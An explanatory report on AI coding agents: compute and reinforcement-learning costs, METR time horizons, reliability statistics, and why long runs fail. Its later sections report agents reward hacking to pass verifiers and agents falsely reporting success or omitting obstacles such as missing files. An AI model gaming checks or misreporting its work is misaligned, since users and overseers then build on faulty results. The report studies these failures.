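Agents can also stop making progress long before they use up a large budget. Zhang and colleagues describe a system called CORAL, in which several agents worked on a GPU program with a budget of 1 billion tokens. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and they used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. Budgets as large as MirrorCode's 10 billion tokens per attempt are useful only if the agent keeps trying new things.

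CORAL restarted agents that had stalled, but it restored their old conversations, including the decision that nothing was left to do. Zheng and colleagues studied the opposite approach, in which the harness abandons a stalled run and starts again from nothing. This scored 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 lower on FrontierSWE than restarting only when the agent quit, because it threw away useful work. Stalled runs with low scores often had the most left to gain. How long a run had been stuck helped predict how soon it would improve, but not by how much. The size of the improvement depended on how far the run's score was below what other runs had achieved on the same task.

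Keeping the code and clearing only the conversation seems to work better. Lyu and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol on the tool for displaying differences between files, after a single agent had worked on it for many hours. When the agent continued its old conversation, it spent an hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents that started from the same code with an empty conversation tried a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the five other comparisons, the final scores were close.

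Zhang and colleagues built a system around this idea. The harness stores the best programs and the results of every experiment, and each agent starts with a short, newly written context. On the processor task, the harness matched the best competing system's final result with the same model and about a fourteenth of the tokens. On each of four FrontierSWE projects, however, it was behind the best competitor after 175 million tokens but ahead after 700 million. Most of these comparisons use one run per system because a single run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

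## How has growth in compute extended what agents can do?

A larger budget helps a model only up to a point, and can't explain how time horizons grew from seconds to more than a day. Developers have also used far more compute to train each new model, and users have used far more to run them. Training methods improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of agents' progress came from compute itself.

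### How a model learns from coding tasks

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks.

Until about 2023, most progress came from pre-training. The compute used for it grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to Oxford researcher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but soon retired that model, and developers shifted their attention to reinforcement learning.

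For a coding task, a common form of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The harness gives the model a project with a bug, and keeps a set of tests that fail until someone fixes it.
2. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, each time in a fresh copy of the project. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the runs differ.
3. At the end of each run, the verifier runs the tests. The run gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
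4. The training software compares each reward with the average. If two of the eight runs pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful runs are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below.
5. The software adjusts the model so that the choices it made in the better runs become more likely and those in the worse runs less likely. It then moves on to other tasks.

In mathematical terms, step 5 moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

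Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*yᵢ*),

where *rᵢ* is the reward of run *i*, *r̄* is the average reward, and *p*(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the model assigns to everything it wrote in that run. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability fastest.

A model can learn to fix bugs in training without being shown how. If attempts that begin by reproducing the error pass more often, the model will learn to begin that way. But developers need many tasks with reliable verifiers. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such training environments.

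### Why long tasks are expensive to train on

In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail grade gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the run. A 10-million-token run therefore teaches the model no more than a 10,000-token run, although it uses at least a thousand times as much compute. In pre-training, the model learns something from every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

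The result also doesn't show which of the run's many steps mattered. If an agent makes 500 good decisions and then one fatal mistake, the training software makes all 501 less likely. Over many runs, training should still make good decisions more likely overall, but it needs more runs when each run is longer.

Long tasks are also usually hard. If a model attempts a task eight times and every run fails, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. With a 25% chance of success per run, about 90% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. With a 1% chance, only about 8% do, and the compute used for the other groups is wasted. Developers can reduce this waste by choosing tasks that the model already solves some of the time, or by giving partial credit.

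Even successful training can be slow. If each run takes ten hours and the software waits for all runs to finish before each update to the model, a thousand updates take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, a set of notes on an essay by Jack Morris, says current training uses a few hundred to a few thousand updates. It adds that expensive AI chips can sit idle while ordinary processors compile code and run tests.

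Even when they are busy, chips run more slowly in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model has to generate its runs one token at a time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

### How fast has training compute grown?

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

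More recent figures cover companies' total spending, which includes the cost of serving customers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year.

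Developers rarely reveal how they divide training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Ord thinks reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models in 2024. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grew extremely fast. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

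Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 coding model than was used to pre-train the underlying model. The article concludes that the same is now true of the leading AI companies, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total compute used for training, because they started from so little. The table shows how that total changes when a developer uses ten times as much reinforcement learning and keeps pre-training fixed at 1 unit of compute.

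| Reinforcement learning before | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

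Ord also argues that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance only a little. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase, so getting from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

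Later models fit this pattern. The next major model, o3, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, though Ord had to assume that its training had grown tenfold again.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read from charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers. Better methods can also reduce the figure. In one comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer reinforcement learning method as with a standard one, and doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold to 100-fold. That comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI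 achieved the same improvement, but OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs.

### Spending on agents at OpenAI

Spending on agent use has recently grown much faster than spending on training. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had been doubling roughly every month. The estimate uses the API prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

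OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each one that a person worked. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people did.

Growth was uneven. In the chart Willison (2026) describes, the median per researcher was close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It levelled off until late July, then reached about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the final jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single new model accounts for much of the recent growth, and it would be a mistake to project another year of monthly doublings, which would take the median to about $2.5 million a day.

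A few people outside OpenAI's research teams spend even more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports on Peter Steinberger, who works for OpenAI and develops the open-source agent OpenClaw. His three-person team ran about 100 Codex agents and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. OpenAI paid the bill, which comes to about $14,500 per person per day and $2.16 per million tokens.

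Most companies can't spend like this. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible, and then introduced spending limits.

### Cheaper tokens, bigger jobs

These bills grew while the price per token for a given level of performance was falling sharply. According to Epoch AI, that price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has also estimated that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

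The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they need. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. The cost fell only by a factor of about three, because each token was almost three times as expensive. Taking such changes into account, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that this may be too optimistic because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

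Companies can also run agents more efficiently on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

But people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over the seven years of METR's time-horizon data, the number of tokens a model generates per task grew about 100,000-fold, while models became about 4,000 times larger. The hardest tasks agents can do can now cost more than ever, even though tasks they could barely do last year have become cheap.

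### Are agents becoming expensive compared with people?

A longer task also costs more when a person does it. Ord therefore asks how much an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay equally competitive with people. If their costs grow faster than that, their time horizons will include tasks long before it makes economic sense to use agents for them.

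Ord used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It shows how each model's time horizon changes with the money spent per task, and compares this with people, who cost about $120 an hour. Each model's time horizon rises quickly at first and then levels off. The table shows some of Ord's readings from the chart.

| Model | Cheapest rate per human hour | Rate near the model's longest horizon |
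|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | – | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend, and that practical uses of agents will increasingly lag behind it. Ord also notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older o1, which probably made o3 and GPT-5 seem several times more expensive than they were.

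More seriously, the budget and the horizon in this calculation apply to different tasks. METR fits each horizon to all the tasks, so successes on eight-hour tasks can raise a horizon of two hours. A budget large enough to reach the full horizon has to cover those eight-hour tasks too, so dividing it by two hours makes the hourly rate far too high.

METR's public data also include the tokens used in individual runs, so their cost can be calculated more directly. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this percentage was no higher for newer models than for older ones. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, so 3% is probably too low as an average for all runs, but that bias would less easily explain the lack of an upward trend.

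David Rein of METR suggests one reason why costs might rise in proportion to task length. He says in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that human time is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task requires. If a task twice as long takes about twice as many actions, the agent's cost per human hour stays roughly the same, apart from the extra cost of rereading a longer history. MirrorCode's gotree run was also cheap, at about $3 or less per human hour.

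METR has since proposed a measure for work where more spending keeps improving the result, such as making a program faster. The "expenditure horizon", as The Decoder explains, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The budget includes wages, the cost of running the AI and the compute for experiments. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and the person above it. An agent with low hourly costs can still have a short expenditure horizon if it soon stops finding ways to improve the result.

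### What explains longer time horizons?

The growth in time horizons has three main explanations: developers used more training compute, they found better methods, or evaluators and users spent more on each task.

Higher spending per task contributes the least to the growth in agents' time horizons. METR's data since 2024 show horizons doubling about every three months even when runs that cost more than 1/32 of a person's wage count as failures, which is almost the same rate as with no limit. The AI Security Institute also found that newer models solve more tasks than their predecessors with the same number of tokens. Models use more tokens on longer tasks, but a weaker model given the same number would usually fail.

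Training compute and better methods are harder to separate, because both improved steadily for years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, approach the problem with a simple model. They assume that a time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the methods *A*, so that

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

If horizons grow as a power of *AC*, then

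log *Y* = α + γ(log *A* + log *C*),

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to either factor. Better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. If compute for experiments is the only thing limiting the search for better methods, *A* ends up growing in proportion to it on a logarithmic scale. Horizons then grow in proportion to compute too, and halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time that horizons take to double.

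Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The effect seemed to weaken for the largest models, though less so after the researchers corrected for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and training data. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

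The team estimates that better methods have had the same effect each year as multiplying compute by about 3.5. Epoch AI finds that training compute itself has grown fivefold a year. Based on these two rates, about 56% of the growth in horizons would come directly from compute and 44% from methods. This split is rough, and some of the gains from methods also came from compute, which was used to run experiments.

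This explanation fits the years up to 2025 better than the period since. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate. In METR's November 2026 trend, horizons grow tenfold a year, so if the explanation still held, compute would also be growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's threefold and fourfold figures for spending growth are well below that, and chips are not getting cheaper fast enough to make up the difference, so something else must have contributed to the acceleration.

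Reinforcement learning is the most obvious candidate for a new method that made a modest amount of compute unusually valuable. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so the company's gains over 18 months came from later training alone. That training initially added little to the total cost. A model based on total compute would not capture its effect.

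More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a large jump in capability. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that scaling it up might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about two hours. Greenblatt estimates that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically, so progress was around 50% faster than the historical rate.

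The other possible cause is AI's own contribution to research, which METR believes produced most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that if METR is right, extra labour alone roughly doubled the pace of research, which would rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back. It would also undermine Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only compute limits the search for better methods. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should conclude instead that progress has become easier, for example because of reinforcement learning.

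### Has growth slowed as predicted?

If the acceleration came from reinforcement learning while it still used little compute, growth in time horizons should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. Ord expected one or two more jumps from using 10 or 100 times as much compute for it, and then "the end of the line". This reasoning was the basis for the early-2026 forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, back to a doubling every seven months.

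The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November shows no such slowdown so far. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further.

The horizons are less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year of doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours, and a year of doubling every 3.6 months to about 53. The best public models reached 27 hours, which corresponds to doubling roughly every five months. But METR used different tasks for the two measurements, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, so this comparison can't establish the growth rate. Naam finds slower growth in practical work too. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew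 much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

Several factors may explain why growth didn't slow more clearly. Total training compute kept growing, so developers could increase reinforcement learning without cutting anything else. They probably also made reinforcement learning more efficient, as Epoch AI had expected. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pre-training, which gave the company a second way to improve its models. The forecast also allowed the slowdown to last into 2027, so it could still prove partly right.

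A shortage of compute could slow progress later. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and calculated that agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. These dates assume the slower growth in horizons seen up to 2025. At METR's November pace, agents would reach the one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

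## How reliable are agents on long tasks, and why do they fail?

An agent rebuilt nearly all of gotree in one 14-hour run. Long runs like this would almost never succeed if agents got each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruined the result. The chance of getting through 100 steps would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 would be 0.004%.

The argument ignores the fact that agents can notice mistakes and repair them. An agent that edits the wrong line of code often sees a test fail, and only the code it hands in at the end counts. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes. Then only 0.1% of its steps do lasting harm, and its chance of success is 0.999^100, or 90%, for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. In general, if an agent makes mistakes at a rate *e* and repairs a share *r* of them, its chance of success over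 *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

Repairing nine mistakes out of ten therefore helps as much as making only a tenth as many. The formula is too simple, though, because repairs take extra steps and sometimes cause new damage. The share *r* also depends on the kind of mistake. It is higher for syntax errors, which a compiler always reports, than for misunderstandings of the request, which a compiler can't detect.

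The simple argument works better where agents get no such feedback. In Mittal's synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances, success fell by a roughly constant factor with each added operation in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

### A half-life for agents

The same idea works with human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

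*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Solving for *t* gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three tasks in a row at 80% each would all succeed 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The 99% horizon should be 0.014 times the 50% horizon. The table applies the model to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026.

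| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task, for a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes |

The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

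Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Measured 80% horizons are shorter

METR publishes 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones, and the table compares some of them with Ord's prediction. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper. Those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that relays METR's results. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's February 2026 estimates.

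| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 h | about 1 h | 4 h 40 min |

The prediction is close for Sonnet and far off for Opus 4.6. With a half-life of 14.5 hours, Opus 4.6 should complete 95% of one-hour tasks, but METR's curve puts the figure at 80%, which means about four times as many failures as predicted.

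Part of this gap comes from how METR calculates the numbers. It doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately but reads it off the curve that gives the 50% horizon, using a formula that METR (2026) sets out:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

When β is small, the curve is flat and the two horizons are far apart. METR (2026) warns in its January 2026 note on limitations that doing better on the hardest tasks can therefore shorten a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten it, and Opus 4.6 had some. The fitting error that METR corrected in March also made the February curve too flat. But the correction only reduced the 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12, far too little to explain a fourteenfold difference between the two horizons.

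The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are also uncertain because both lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. So a slightly worse agent could have an 80% horizon of only a few minutes.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis that allowed the failure rate to change with time, using the curve

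*p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, rises during the task if κ is larger, and falls if it is smaller. The estimates for AI models were all below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Agents would then be most likely to fail early on, and people even more so.

But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent completes 80% of all tasks that take 44 minutes, because it succeeds on about 60% of the hard ones and nearly all the easy ones. At 4.9 hours it completes 50%, succeeding on 97% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15% of its 50% horizon, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Failures appear to slow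 down in the overall curve because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The last three models in the table meet this condition, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is borderline. In a simulation where every task had a constant failure rate, the method that had changed Ord's mind gave a κ of 0.53. A κ below 1 is therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work. The same curve could even arise if the failure rate rose during every task.

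An agent with a 14.5-hour horizon will fail some one-hour tasks however often it tries them, but it may do many much longer ones without trouble. A task's length is therefore a poor guide to whether to delegate it.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Many jobs are only worth automating if the agent almost never fails, so a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one, but it is nearly impossible to measure. Ord notes that the curve with κ and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the curve with κ gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate would imply a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while METR's formula with the February figures gives nine seconds. Nine seconds is hard to believe for a model that helped write a C compiler, but METR's suite has few tasks that could establish the right number.

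To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers need a perfect score on roughly 300 different tasks or more, since an agent with a 99% success rate on each task has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. METR's January note also gives a figure of about 300 highly varied tasks, but for *each* range of task lengths. METR's January suite had 228 tasks in total. Repeating the same tasks would not solve the problem, since they may not include the rare task that the agent fails.

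The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. By comparison, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

The growth rate of horizons is easier to estimate than their length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon. If METR's flatter curve is right, the lag would be much longer.

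### How often does an agent succeed every time?

Repeated runs measure reliability more directly. While pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task will solve about 41% of tasks in all four of four attempts, a measure called pass^4. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average score but a pass^4 of 80%. Users of the first agent should check its results and retry when they are wrong, but retrying doesn't help with the second, so its users need to find out which tasks not to give it.

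On METR's tasks, agents are closer to the second kind. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao also cites, calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of its runs. On average across models, that length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If that ratio also holds for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to about 11 or 12 hours when all four runs have to succeed.

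The leading models of late 2026 sometimes fail very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every group they got at least one of four tries right. But they got all four right in an average of only 86% of groups (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

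Most of that drop is what chance errors would produce over repeated tries, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed 89% of the time. The best models therefore seem to make occasional slips almost anywhere, whereas on METR's tasks they fail consistently on particular ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. The test uses single questions rather than agent runs, but a slip on 3% of steps would ruin most long runs if the agent could not repair the damage, and an agent that misreads a screenshot may get no error message.

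### Long tasks are harder than their parts

Repeated runs also help to answer the question that the curve can't, which is whether the failure rate changes during a task. If it is constant, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is exactly as hard as completing a four-hour task of the same kind:

(2^(−*t*/*h*))⁴ = 2^(−4*t*/*h*).

This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for any mixture of them, as long as short and long tasks are equally varied in difficulty. The ordinary horizon should then be four times as long as the horizon for four successes out of four, but it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. Four successful runs of a one-hour task are therefore about as hard as one successful run of a 2.3-hour task. Longer tasks seem to be harder than their length alone would explain.

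Zhao's own estimates mostly agree. In METR's January data, results for nine of the ten leading models clearly pointed to a rising failure rate. But when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none clearly did, so METR's guesses about task lengths may explain some of the effect.

It also has two possible explanations. Agents may fail more often as a task goes on, for example because small errors accumulate, or long tasks may be harder from the first step. Zhao shows that results recorded only at the end of a task generally can't separate these explanations. Zhao therefore ran an experiment in which every step could be checked. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. For each pair of numbers from the lists, it had to multiply its current result by the first and add the second. A 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task.

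The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when the task continued to step 48. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen.

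When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value after step 24 and asked for the rest as a separate task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Both models are small and neither was working as an agent, so the effect may be larger or smaller in coding. But the result is a good reason to divide a long job at points where a test can confirm that the work so far is correct.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

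Some researchers read the records of failed runs to learn what the agent did wrong, because success rates don't show this. Kwa and colleagues sorted GPT-4's and o1's failures into five groups.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023), 31 runs | o1, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
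| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Loops went from the most common cause of failure to a rare one, and half of o1's failures came from stopping too soon. The samples are small and o1 probably failed on harder tasks, but quitting early was still common in the 2026 runs that Zheng and colleagues analysed. Repetition is not a reliable sign of failure, since most of the successful runs in the TokenEconomizer study repeated an error at some point.

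A restart or a new approach can often help an agent that is stuck or has stopped early. A lost requirement is harder to deal with, because the agent has no sign that anything is missing. During compaction, for example, the summary may leave out the user's request to keep an old file format working. No error message will appear, and if no test covers the format, the agent will report success.

Agents find it just as hard to detect when they have misread intent, and better models still make this mistake. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR does not report how often these mistakes occurred,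 but it considered them alongside other evidence when it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Ordinary office work may expose such weaknesses more than benchmarks do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

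In other failures, the agent tries to pass the verifier's checks instead of doing what the user wants. This reward hacking occurred in about a tenth of SWE-Marathon runs. Its rate differed widely between models of the same generation, which suggests that it depends heavily on how developers train a model and not just on how capable the model is.

### When the agent's report is wrong

Any of these failures does more harm if the agent reports success. If the agent instead reports that a file was missing, for example, the user can supply it and start another run. Otherwise, the user may build on the faulty result for weeks.

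False reports were the main problem in the scientific papers that Welleck had agents write. False reports are probably far rarer in everyday coding, since Welleck's agents had to produce a finished paper whether or not their research had worked. But the papers show that agents often misreport when the task rewards a result that looks complete and no program checks the claims.

Agents sometimes fail to report problems they ran into, and newer models do not always do this less often. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

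OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduces these omissions. Since the models can report an obstacle when instructed to, the problem seems to be at least partly habit. Developers who run the same models in another harness may have to add similar instructions.

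## Does agents' code hold up in real software projects?

Code that passes its tests can still be unfit for use. It might fix the reported bug but break another feature, duplicate something the project already has, or be so convoluted that the next person to change it introduces a new bug. Lattner similarly complained that parts of the agents' C compiler seemed designed to pass the tests. Software projects therefore usually have someone read a pull request before merging it into the main version of the code. In open-source projects, the maintainers decide whether to merge it.

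### Would maintainers merge it?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written the code.

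The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, it scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' review than on the automatic tests.

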